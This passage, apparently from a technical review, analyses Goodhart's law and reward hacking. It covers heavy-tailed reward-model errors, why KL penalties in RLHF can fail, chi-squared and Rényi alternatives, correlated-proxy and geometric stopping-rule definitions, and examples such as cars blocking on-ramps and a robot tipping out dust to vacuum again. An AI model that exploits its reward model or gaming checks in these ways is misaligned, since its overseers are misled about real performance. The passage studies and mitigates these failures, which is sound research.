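The average goal value peaks when the selector keeps about the top tenth of the options. Stopping at the top 49% would miss more than a third of the possible gain, while continuing to the top 0.1% would lose about two thirds of it. The rule is mainly useful as a reminder that a correlation measured over all options doesn't reveal the shape of the error's tail. Two proxies with the same correlation of 0.9 can behave in opposite ways under strong selection.

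### When the error depends on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which optimizing the proxy lowers the average goal without limit. The goal is never above zero, and worse values are exponentially rarer. For every value g of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so the proxy is right on average about both good and bad options. Its only flaw is that the error has heavier tails for worse options. The error's density falls with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − g), which is 5 for the best options and approaches 4 for terrible ones.

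Terrible options therefore have slightly more frequent extreme errors. At high thresholds, each tenfold rise in the threshold multiplies the odds of an option with g = −9, relative to one with g = 0, by about 8. The same happens with even worse values at even higher thresholds, so the average goal value tends to minus infinity. Checking the proxy for bias or comparing its typical error across options would not reveal the flaw.

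The construction is artificial, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a related problem in a simulated recommender system. The system learns from a user whose stated preferences drift toward whatever the system has already shown. The proxy is the user's predicted satisfaction, and the prediction gives the user's original taste ten times as much weight as it should have. Across 100,000 randomly generated versions of the algorithm, the proxy score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true score of 56,539, but the version that the proxy ranked first had a proxy score of 61,099 and a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but they suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users may often produce heavy-tailed errors, as it seems to in financial markets.

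Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence in detail. In the first, the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The average goal among options above a high threshold m is then about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, this is 0.8m if the two are independent. It rises to 1.33m if c = −0.4, because the proxy then tends to understate the value of good options, and falls to 0.68m if c = 0.4. In all three cases, the goal grows without limit even as its correlation with the proxy weakens.

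Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal's variance, a, to exceed the discrepancy's variance, b. A weaker condition is enough. If c is the covariance of the goal and the discrepancy, a + c only has to be positive, which means that the goal and the proxy are positively correlated over all options. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of threshold, but nobody would have chosen that proxy, because it is negatively correlated with the goal over all options.

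They conclude that dependence between goal and discrepancy doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, which is true of jointly normal variables but not in general. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample. The goal follows a standard normal distribution. For mediocre options, whose goal value lies between −1 and 1, the proxy has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. For all other options, the proxy is exactly right. The error therefore has a light tail and averages zero at every goal value, yet at a threshold of 6, mediocre options pass more than a million times as often as options worth at least 6. The paper says that the average goal among passing options tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better mediocre options pass more often than the worse ones. The counterexample still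 holds, since the average would rise without limit if the same noise were independent of the goal.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the error depends on the goal and has a heavy tail. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and options with low goal values tend to have large errors. When the tail exponent is 3, an option with a goal value of 0.01 has a 37% chance of an error above 10, while an option with a goal value of 1 has almost no chance of one. Selecting for a high proxy value then drives the average goal down to its minimum of zero. Unlike independent noise, this error makes selection much worse than choosing at random.

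In this case, the harm comes from the link between low value and large error, and the thickness of the tail only determines which threshold corresponds to a given strictness. The average goal is close to the fraction of options that pass the threshold, so if someone keeps the top millionth, the average goal is about a millionth whether the exponent is 3 or 4. A lighter tail seems to do more harm at equal thresholds because far fewer options pass. At a threshold of 100, the average goal is about 0.0001 if the exponent is 3 and 0.000001 if it is 4.

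### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers of language models optimize a proxy whenever they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fit a reward model to people's judgments of responses, then train the language model to get high scores from it. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they subtract a penalty for departing from a base model. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

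D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the base model's probability of giving response x and P(x) is the trained model's.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may fail if the reward is heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy makes rewards above some very high level t more frequent. In the following illustration, rewards under the base model follow the power law from the earlier example, with an average of 2, and the new policy's reward exceeds t with probability 10/t.

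| Level t | Chance of exceeding t, base model | Chance, new policy | Average reward, new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 22 | 0.0013 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 22 | 0.000017 |

The average reward stays at 22 while the penalty falls almost to zero. The policy in the last row behaves exactly like the base model except in about one in a million responses. Those rare responses are far more likely than before, but the penalty includes only the logarithm of that increase, multiplied by the responses' small probability. With exponential rewards, the same strategy has a KL divergence of about 10 no matter how high t is, because the base model's chance of exceeding t shrinks too fast.

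If the goal has a light tail, a policy this close to the base model can't have a much higher average goal. Kwa and colleagues call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning that the proxy reward grows without limit while the goal ends up no better than under the base model. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the goal to get worse. They extend the proof to language models, where each step adds a piece of text and the reward depends only on the finished response. This part of the argument doesn't assume that error and goal are independent.

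The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is likely to find them if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, as some do. The policy can then use that divergence to write better responses or to exploit errors. Once the exploits earn enormous rewards, exploiting less often lowers the reward more than giving up some quality does.

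When the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, training on M also raises the goal. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight w multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(M/w), up to a constant. Because M = G + ξ, this factor is the product of e^(G/w) and e^(ξ/w). The goal's distribution therefore shifts exactly as it would if developers trained on the goal itself with the same weight. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the goal has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as w approaches zero.

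That conclusion holds only if the tail is slightly lighter than the theorem requires. The theorem's definition of light-tailed includes exponential noise. But for the exponential noise in the example, e^(ξ/w) has an infinite average once w falls to 1, so there is no best policy at lower weights. When w is above 1, the share of good responses stays below 0.73, the same ceiling as for selection by threshold.

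Kwa and colleagues prove that the division between light and heavy tails applies to selection by threshold as well as to KL penalties. If the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value grows without limit as the threshold rises. The same ratio set the odds in the example with good and worthless options. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal value returns to what it was without selection. This second result partly answers a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. Their numerical calculations suggested that under log-normal noise, which is heavy-tailed, the average goal value rises, falls and then rises again. They doubted that the calculations were reliable, and even if the second rise is real, it can't last, because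 log-normal noise meets the conditions for a return to the starting value.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which gives much more weight to large changes in probability. In its simplest version, the logarithm of Σ P(x)²/Q(x), all three policies in the table have a divergence of about 4.6, so pushing the exploits further into the tail no longer lowers the penalty. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward for a class of tails that are heavy but lighter than a power law. The guarantee covers only the proxy, so the goal can still get worse while a policy stays within the limit.

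They tested the idea by raising a reward model's scores to powers as high as the tenth, which keeps the order of the responses but thickens the tail. A stronger reward model's scores stood in for the goal. During training, those scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and leveled off with a Rényi penalty.

### Conflicting labels

"Weak" and "strong" have no common meaning in this literature. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define them by correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes, based mainly on the average goal. In the *no Goodhart* case, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the *benign* case, the goal reaches its maximum even though the correlation vanishes. In the *weak* case, the average goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the *strong* case it falls to its minimum.

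| Situation | Average goal as selection tightens | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise, normal goal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign | Not catastrophic |
| Independent exponential noise, bounded goal | Levels off above its starting value | Weak | Weak | Not catastrophic |
| Independent power-law noise, bounded goal | Rises, then falls to its starting value | Strong | Weak | Catastrophic |
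| Power-law noise, larger when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong | Catastrophic |

The third row causes the most confusion because the same result counts as strong, weak or catastrophic depending on the paper. Majka and El-Mhamdi write that the strong case occurs when the average goal decreases, which would include the third row, but their formal definition excludes it. Their formal definitions also overlap. In the first row, the correlation shrinks toward zero but is positive at every threshold, so the case qualifies as both "benign" and "no Goodhart".

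Some machine-learning researchers use "the strong version of Goodhart's law" in another sense, to mean that the goal ends up far worse than if nobody had optimized. They borrow the idea from overfitting, in which a model trained for too long on one set of examples keeps improving on those examples while it gets worse on new ones. Only the last row of the table could qualify. They also argue that selecting for noise explains why results disappoint people but not why they get worse in absolute terms. The theorems only partly support this, because independent heavy-tailed noise alone can bring the goal down from its peak but can't push the average of a selected group below the starting value.

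### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one built on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, on one with 7 billion. They gave each model 30,000 strings of random tokens and also gave Starling 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the chat model's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Strictly speaking, no reward model's scores have a heavy tail, because there are only finitely many strings of a given length. In practice, calling the scores heavy-tailed means that a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range that matters.

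Random samples provide little information about the rarest strings, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings that Starling overrated. The best one they found scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, much less reward for its divergence than the policies in the table above. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find a worse case.

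These measurements are of the reward, but the theorems about the goal depend on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues infer that the error is probably light-tailed too, since it would be unusual for a heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error to add up to a light-tailed reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe how that could happen. Suppose a proxy gives ordinary scores to every option, including a few disastrous ones. The goal then has a heavy negative tail, and the error, which is the proxy minus the goal, has a matching heavy positive tail, but neither is visible in the scores. This could plausibly happen with a reward model that fails to recognize rare disasters.

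Selection by threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so an order-preserving rescaling does not change which options are selected. Taking the logarithm of the power-law proxy in the first example would give the scores a light tail, but still only 55% of the top 1% would be good. A light-tailed reward therefore gives some reassurance about training with a KL penalty, where the size of the rewards matters, but much less about picking the highest-scoring response from a large batch.

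Even when scores are light-tailed and well measured, dependence between the error and true utility may still be a problem. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why researchers have seen overoptimization in reward models whose scores look light-tailed. Training that pushes a policy toward errors may also push it toward features that people dislike.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were made for, so the team had to thicken the tails artificially. But they also trained a model to find nonsensical strings that a reward model overrates. With a KL penalty, the scores of these strings had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a Rényi penalty reduced the excess. The tail therefore depends partly on which responses are sampled, and a measurement taken before optimization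 may not describe the scores that optimization produces.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail of the reward distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This is consistent with the other measurements because Hsu and colleagues define "heavy" differently. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum, whereas a reward with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. The variation between prompts is still useful to know about, since an average over many prompts could hide a few with unusual distributions. Hsu and colleagues use their estimates to select responses aggressively for some prompts and cautiously for others.

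Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because a real discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. By "strong" they mean that the goal becomes negatively correlated with the proxy and may even fall without limit. A negative correlation requires only a heavy enough tail, and with independent noise it can at most erase the gains from earlier selection. But an unlimited fall, in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, requires errors whose tails are heaviest for the worst outcomes. The measurements above cannot show whether real errors have that pattern. To find out, researchers would have to measure errors separately for good and bad responses, including very rare ones, using a better judge than the reward model being tested.

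## How much loss counts: reference policies and limited optimization

The disagreement over the word "strong" is partly about which policy to measure losses against. A policy can be worse than one from earlier in training and still be better than the starting policy. Skalse and colleagues count any possible loss, and they left the question of when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization to future work. Later researchers have tried to answer it by measuring losses from a known starting policy or by studying the path that training takes.

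### Four policies

Suppose a robot starts with policy A and can switch to three others.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | −1 |

If D isn't available, training that steadily raises the proxy return goes from A to B to C. The true return rises from 2 to 5 and then falls to 3. The two rewards are a hackable pair, because switching from B to C raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The proxy is also misspecified in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' sense, because C has the highest proxy return but not the highest true return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how far the true return ends below its peak during training, with returns scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Here the drop is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds.

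Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because they compare the result with a reference policy, and a designer who would otherwise have used A is better off with C. But if D is available, training ends with a true return of −1, which is worse than A's.

| Standard | A, B and C available | D also available |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable pair: some switch raises the proxy return and lowers the true return | Yes | Yes |
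| Misspecified: the proxy's best policy is not the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| Drop: the true return ends below its peak | Yes, by 2 | Yes, by 6 |
| "Strong", meaning that further optimization does harm | Yes | Yes |
| "Strong", meaning that the result is worse than no optimization | No | Yes |
| Hacking relative to A, if the rewards are positively correlated under A | No | Yes |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for harm from further optimization, while some other machine-learning researchers use it only for results far worse than the starting point.

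Only the last row needs an assumption about correlation, and we can't check it from the returns in the table. The assumption is about the correlation between proxy and true rewards in the situations that A encounters, not between the returns of the four policies. Suppose A spends half its time in each of two situations, with proxy rewards of 0 and 2 and true rewards of 1 and 3. The average rewards are then 1 and 2, as in the table, and the correlation is 1. Swapping the two true rewards leaves both averages unchanged but makes the correlation −1.

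### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy to exclude unreasonable proxies, such as the negative of the goal, and to set how low the true return must fall for the result to count as reward hacking.

They reason that designers usually have some typical behavior in mind when choosing a proxy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is to keep total commute time low, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy is a sensible choice. But cars trained to maximize average speed block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

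A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that maximizes proxy return.

This definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations that the reference policy never encounters. It also suits learned reward models, because developers train them on people's judgments of an existing policy's behavior. If the model generalizes well to similar behavior, its scores should correlate with the true reward on that behavior.

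### A bound on the true return

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let visit counts be shares of all visits, so that they add up to 1 and a policy's return is its average reward. Let σ_G and σ_M be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any new policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

(gain in true return)/σ_G ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return)/σ_M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

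The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the visit counts have changed:

χ² = Σ (new share − old share)² / old share,

where the sum runs over every pair of state and action.

This follows from rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, and its variance is 1 − r². A new policy can raise the proxy return by raising this remainder, but that increase does not help the designer. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to the remainder's standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come with a gain in true return.

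Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy return by one standard deviation. It might do so by visiting half of the old situations twice as often and dropping the rest, which gives a χ² of 1. The true return must then rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the policy needs a χ² of 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true return may fall.

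For a given χ², a weaker correlation lowers the largest gain the bound can guarantee, even though the formula divides by r. This is because any given proxy gain requires a certain amount of change in the visit counts. When χ² is 1, the bound can't exceed 0.63 standard deviations for r = 0.9, 0.27 for r = 0.5 or 0.10 for r = 0.2.

Developers who train language models usually penalize the KL divergence instead. In the earlier example of policies that exploit rare, enormous rewards, the KL divergence falls almost to zero as the exploits become rarer, but χ² stays near 100 because it depends on the change in frequency itself rather than its logarithm.

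### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The usual penalty also compares the probabilities of actions rather than visit counts, so it can miss a small change in behavior that has large effects over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy. Its action probabilities were similar to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

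They prove that almost every penalty on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement in true return. In their construction, a program in a good state has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. A new policy doubles that chance, say from 1% to 2%. With a long enough horizon, this cuts the good state's share of visits by about a third and raises the bad state's share by about a third. The proxy rewards the bad state and punishes the good one, but it matches the true reward in enough other states that the two correlate positively overall. The penalty averages the difference in action probabilities over all steps, so a longer horizon and a smaller chance of leaving the good state can make it arbitrarily small without removing the loss.

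For a chatbot trained on single responses, a penalty on action probabilities is also a penalty on visit counts, because the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ when developers train models over long conversations or on tasks with tools.

### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the penalty in the traffic and glucose simulators and three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In the fifth environment, a language model trains on a small reward model's scores, while a larger reward model represents the goal.

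In all five cases, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under a plausible reference policy, and optimizing the proxy without a penalty brought the true return below that policy's, so the definition covers them. But Laidlaw and colleagues took several of these cases from earlier work on reward hacking, so the tests can't show whether the definition also includes cases that nobody would call hacking.

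The next table gives the median true return over five training runs. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
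| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty on visit counts beat the usual penalty on action probabilities in every environment. In the traffic and glucose simulators, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%, and a KL penalty on the states visited did better, with a return of −10.24. The advantage of using visit counts instead of action probabilities is therefore clearer than the advantage of using chi-squared instead of KL.

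These results are somewhat better than a designer could expect in practice. For each kind of penalty, the table shows the strength that gave the highest true return, which a designer who has only the proxy can't identify. The recommended strength in the theorem is σ_M√(1 − r²), but calculating it requires an estimate of r. Visit counts are also harder to compare than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart, then estimate the divergence from its output.

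The language-model experiment has no result for training on the true reward because it used a larger reward model as a stand-in. That model was more accurate than the proxy but was still a proxy itself, so enough optimization could hack it too.

### Where the correlation misleads

The guarantee can be too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r below 1, there are environments in which some policy improves both returns but the bound never rises above zero. In their construction for r = 0.5, the program chooses two thirds of the time between a good action, worth 1 under both rewards, and a bad action, worth −1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The rest of the time it has no choice, and the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is −1. The reference policy picks the good action half the time. Always picking it would raise the true return from 0 to 0.67, but the bound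 guarantees only that the return won't fall by more than 0.49. A designer who maximizes the bound would therefore keep the reference policy.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) criticizes the method because it optimizes against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantees for the wider class of correlated proxies. The paper instead looks for the policy that performs best under the worst-case reward consistent with a given correlation.

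A more basic problem is that r depends on how the true reward is written. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step when the floor is clean, while the dust-bag sensor gives a reward when the robot vacuums a floor that is still dirty. If the reference policy vacuums a dirty floor with probability ½ at each step, the correlation is −0.67, so the sensor isn't a correlated proxy. Therefore, tipping out the dust and vacuuming it up again can't count as reward hacking, even though it lowers the true return from 8.18 to 4.74.

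But a reward of 9 for vacuuming and −9 for tipping gives every policy the same true return as before. Because the reference robot never tips, a goal written this way has a correlation of exactly 1 with the sensor, and endless tipping counts as hacking.

Rewriting the goal can also let the negative of the original goal qualify as a correlated proxy. A reward of −1 for every step with a clean floor ranks all policies in the reverse of the owner's order, but its correlation with the rewritten goal is 0.67. Hackability avoids this problem because it depends only on returns, which the rewriting does not change.

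Whether a change counts as hacking also depends on the reference policy. With B as the reference instead of A, moving to C would count as hacking, because the true return would fall from 5 to 3. A robot that always waits on a dirty floor can't serve as a reference, because both rewards are zero at every step and so have no correlation.

### Repairing a proxy by comparison

A penalty for departing from the reference policy works well only if that policy is fairly good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the reference policy for comparison instead. They train a policy on the proxy, show a judge examples of its behavior alongside the reference policy's, and ask which is better. They use the answers to learn a correction to the proxy, then retrain the policy and repeat.

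The ideal correction is −ξ, the negative of the discrepancy, since adding it to the proxy gives the true reward. When the proxy ranks two behaviors in the wrong order, it may be overrating the worse one or underrating the better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume at first that it overrates the worse one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve behavior that the proxy rates too highly. They also leave the proxy unchanged where its ranking matches the judge's. They weaken both of these biases over successive rounds so that the method can still correct other errors.

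They prove that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's, so the repaired proxy isn't hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It also isn't hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition if the set of policies contains only the trained and reference policies.

The two definitions give the same test on these two policies, apart from ties and the condition on correlation. Hackability is therefore stricter mainly because it covers more policies. C is acceptable compared with A alone, but adding B to the set makes the pair of reward functions hackable.

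The proof assumes that the judge never makes mistakes, sees every pair of behaviors the two policies could produce, and prefers the behavior in each pair that departs less from optimal decisions. The experiments used a simulated judge that made random errors and compared total rewards, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

Even under ideal conditions, the method can stop too soon. Suppose the four policies are separate one-step choices and A is the reference. Training on the proxy first picks D. The judge prefers A, so the correction lowers D's proxy value below A's. The next round picks C, which the judge prefers to A. The proxy already ranks C above A, so the correction changes nothing, and the robot never tries B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example and propose extra exploration for such cases, but they left it out of their experiments because it is intractable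 in complex environments.

They tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. In all four, it produced policies better than the reference policy and by the end did at least as well as every alternative, including the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. It also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialized. In the glucose simulator, however, training on the repaired reward for longer than the repair process had eventually made the results worse. Passing a comparison with the reference policy at one level of optimization doesn't guarantee passing it at a higher level.

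### Why the true return rises and then falls

Comparing only the start and the end ignores the path between them. Karwowski and colleagues explain that path using the geometry of visit counts, which Skalse helped develop in both papers. The visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and policies that never choose at random are at its corners. Each reward is an arrow, as in the proof of Theorem 1 on hackability.

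Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. At first it follows the proxy's arrow, and the true return also rises if that arrow is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can't go straight ahead, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy return. That direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, in which case the true return starts to fall.

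A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let x and y measure changes in visit counts from their starting values. The true return is x and the proxy return is 0.6x + 0.8y, so their gradients are about 53 degrees apart. The constraints are x + 0.5y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.6.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First wall | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
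| Corner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Corner if y can reach 2.4 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

After reaching the first wall, the robot can raise y only by lowering x. The proxy return keeps rising because it gives y more weight than x, but the true return falls. If the second wall is at 1.6, the true return still ends above its starting value, as with policy C, but if the wall is at 2.4, it ends below that value, as with D. The rewards and the first part of the path are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the true return will end lower than it started.

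Each time the optimization path meets a new boundary, it turns further from the direction of the proxy reward, so the proxy return rises less over the same distance. The path can then also point further away from the true reward, which is why the true return becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues. A fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is smaller.

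Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation, this angle doesn't depend on how the true reward is written, because Karwowski and colleagues first remove the parts of each reward that can't affect how policies rank. For the vacuuming robot, the angle between the sensor's reward and either version of the true reward is about 86 degrees, and the angle between the true reward and its negative is always 180 degrees.

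### How often drops occurred

Karwowski and colleagues looked for drops in true return using grid worlds, branching trees and environments with random transitions, the largest of which had 512 states. For each environment, they generated a true reward and an unrelated one at random, then mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They increased the optimization pressure step by step, from near-random behavior toward the policy with the highest proxy return, and recorded the true return at each step.

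The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, although Theorem 1 implies that almost all of the pairs of true and proxy rewards tested were hackable. Hackability was therefore a poor predictor of whether the true return would fall during this kind of training.

The 19.3% comes from random mixtures, and real mistakes are not random mixtures, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that people design. Sampling different environments or proportions would also give a different figure. The figure counts small drops and cases where the true return ended well above that of the starting policy. It leaves out proxies that lower the true return from the first step, because Karwowski and colleagues look for an initial rise.

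### Stopping before the drop

The geometry also leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the true reward's arrow is at most an angle θ from the proxy's. Training should stop when the next step would raise the proxy return, per unit of distance in visit counts, by less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. Each step before that point improves the return under every reward within θ of the proxy, but the next step would lower it under at least one of them.

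In the example above, the proxy's arrow has a length of 1 and sin 53° is 0.8, so the rule stops training when the proxy return rises by less than 0.8 per unit of distance. The proxy return rises by 1 per unit until the first wall and by 0.45 after it, so training stops at the wall, where the true return peaks. If the designer knew the angle was at most 26°, continuing along the wall would be safe, because sin 26° is 0.44, which is less than 0.45.

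The rule loses some true return because it protects against every possible reward within an angle θ of the proxy. If the true return were y instead of x, its arrow would be 37 degrees from the proxy's. A designer who knew only that the angle was at most 53 degrees would still have to stop at the same wall, where the true return would be 0.8, half of the 1.6 available at the corner.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small, but if θ is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as without the rule. If training doesn't slow down steadily as it does in the theory, the rule still prevents a drop but may stop training at a worse point than necessary.

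Karwowski and colleagues also derive a penalty term to add to the training objective. Maximizing the penalized objective gives the policy with the best worst-case return among all policies, including ones off the training path. The objective increases with movement in the proxy's direction and decreases with movement at right angles to it, and the weight on this penalty grows with θ.

### Guarantees and what they cost

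Hackability is the only one of these standards that can be applied without a starting policy or a theory of training. This would be valuable when the optimizer is powerful and poorly understood, and a single loss might be irreversible. But when randomized policies are allowed, only a proxy equivalent to the goal counts as unhackable, so the standard can't help a designer choose among several imperfect proxies.

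Laidlaw and colleagues' standard distinguishes between imperfect proxies, and it suits someone deciding whether to replace an existing system. A city with a working traffic controller needs to know whether a new one would be worse, even if the new one isn't the best possible. But when the reference policy is poor, almost any result meets the standard. If the existing controller causes constant jams, a new one can blatantly exploit the proxy and still pass.

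The verdict can also depend on how often the designer updates the reference. A designer who trains straight from A to C would accept C, but one who stops at B and adopts it as the new reference before continuing would reject C. Frequent updates bring this standard closer to Karwowski and colleagues' measure of a drop from the peak, but they require the designer to measure true return throughout training.

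The bounds are useful when trying out a new policy would be dangerous or expensive. If designers could easily measure the true return of every new policy, they could keep the best one without any guarantee. When they can't, r is easier to estimate than θ because people can judge a sample of what the reference policy already does. To bound θ, a designer needs to know how wrong the proxy could be about every action in every state, including those nobody has observed. But an estimate of r from existing behavior supports a guarantee only for policies that stay close to that behavior, and the policies with the largest gains may not be among them.

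## Causal and adversarial failures: what the rival definitions leave out

A designer can learn from a bound on the loss how far to trust a proxy, but not what to repair when it fails. Two of the taxonomy's categories help with the repair by identifying the source of the failure, which is the regulator's own intervention in causal cases and someone else's response in adversarial ones. The outcome-based definitions leave out both sources, but this matters only if knowing the source would change what the designer does.

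### One drop, three remedies

Suppose a software company scores job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Half the applicants are good at the job. A good applicant's score is 1 plus noise, and a poor applicant's score is noise alone. The noise follows the earlier power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1. The company hires people who score above 2. At first, 80% of them turn out to be good, but a year later only 55% do.

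The company may have raised its bar to 10, where very large errors outweigh skill. It may instead have kept the bar at 2 while applicants learned the rule and padded their scores by up to 0.9 with trivial contributions. Or it may have given all applicants a free course that raised every score by 0.9 without improving anyone's ability.

| Why the share of good hires fell | Now | With the bar at 2 | With the bar at 2.9 |
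|---|---|---|---|
| The company raised the bar to 10 | 55% | 80% | 70% |
| Applicants pad their scores | 55% | 55% | 80% |
| The company's course inflates scores | 55% | 55%, or 80% without the course | 80%, or 70% without the course |

If the company raised its bar too far, it should lower it. If applicants are padding, it should raise the bar. With the bar at 2.9, everyone who would honestly have scored above 2 can still get in, and nobody else. Lowering it to 1.1 would let in every applicant, and half would be poor hires. If the course is to blame, the company can cancel it.

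The average goal value among the people hired falls from 0.80 to 0.55 in all three cases, so a definition based only on that fall can't be used to distinguish them.

### What the definitions hold fixed

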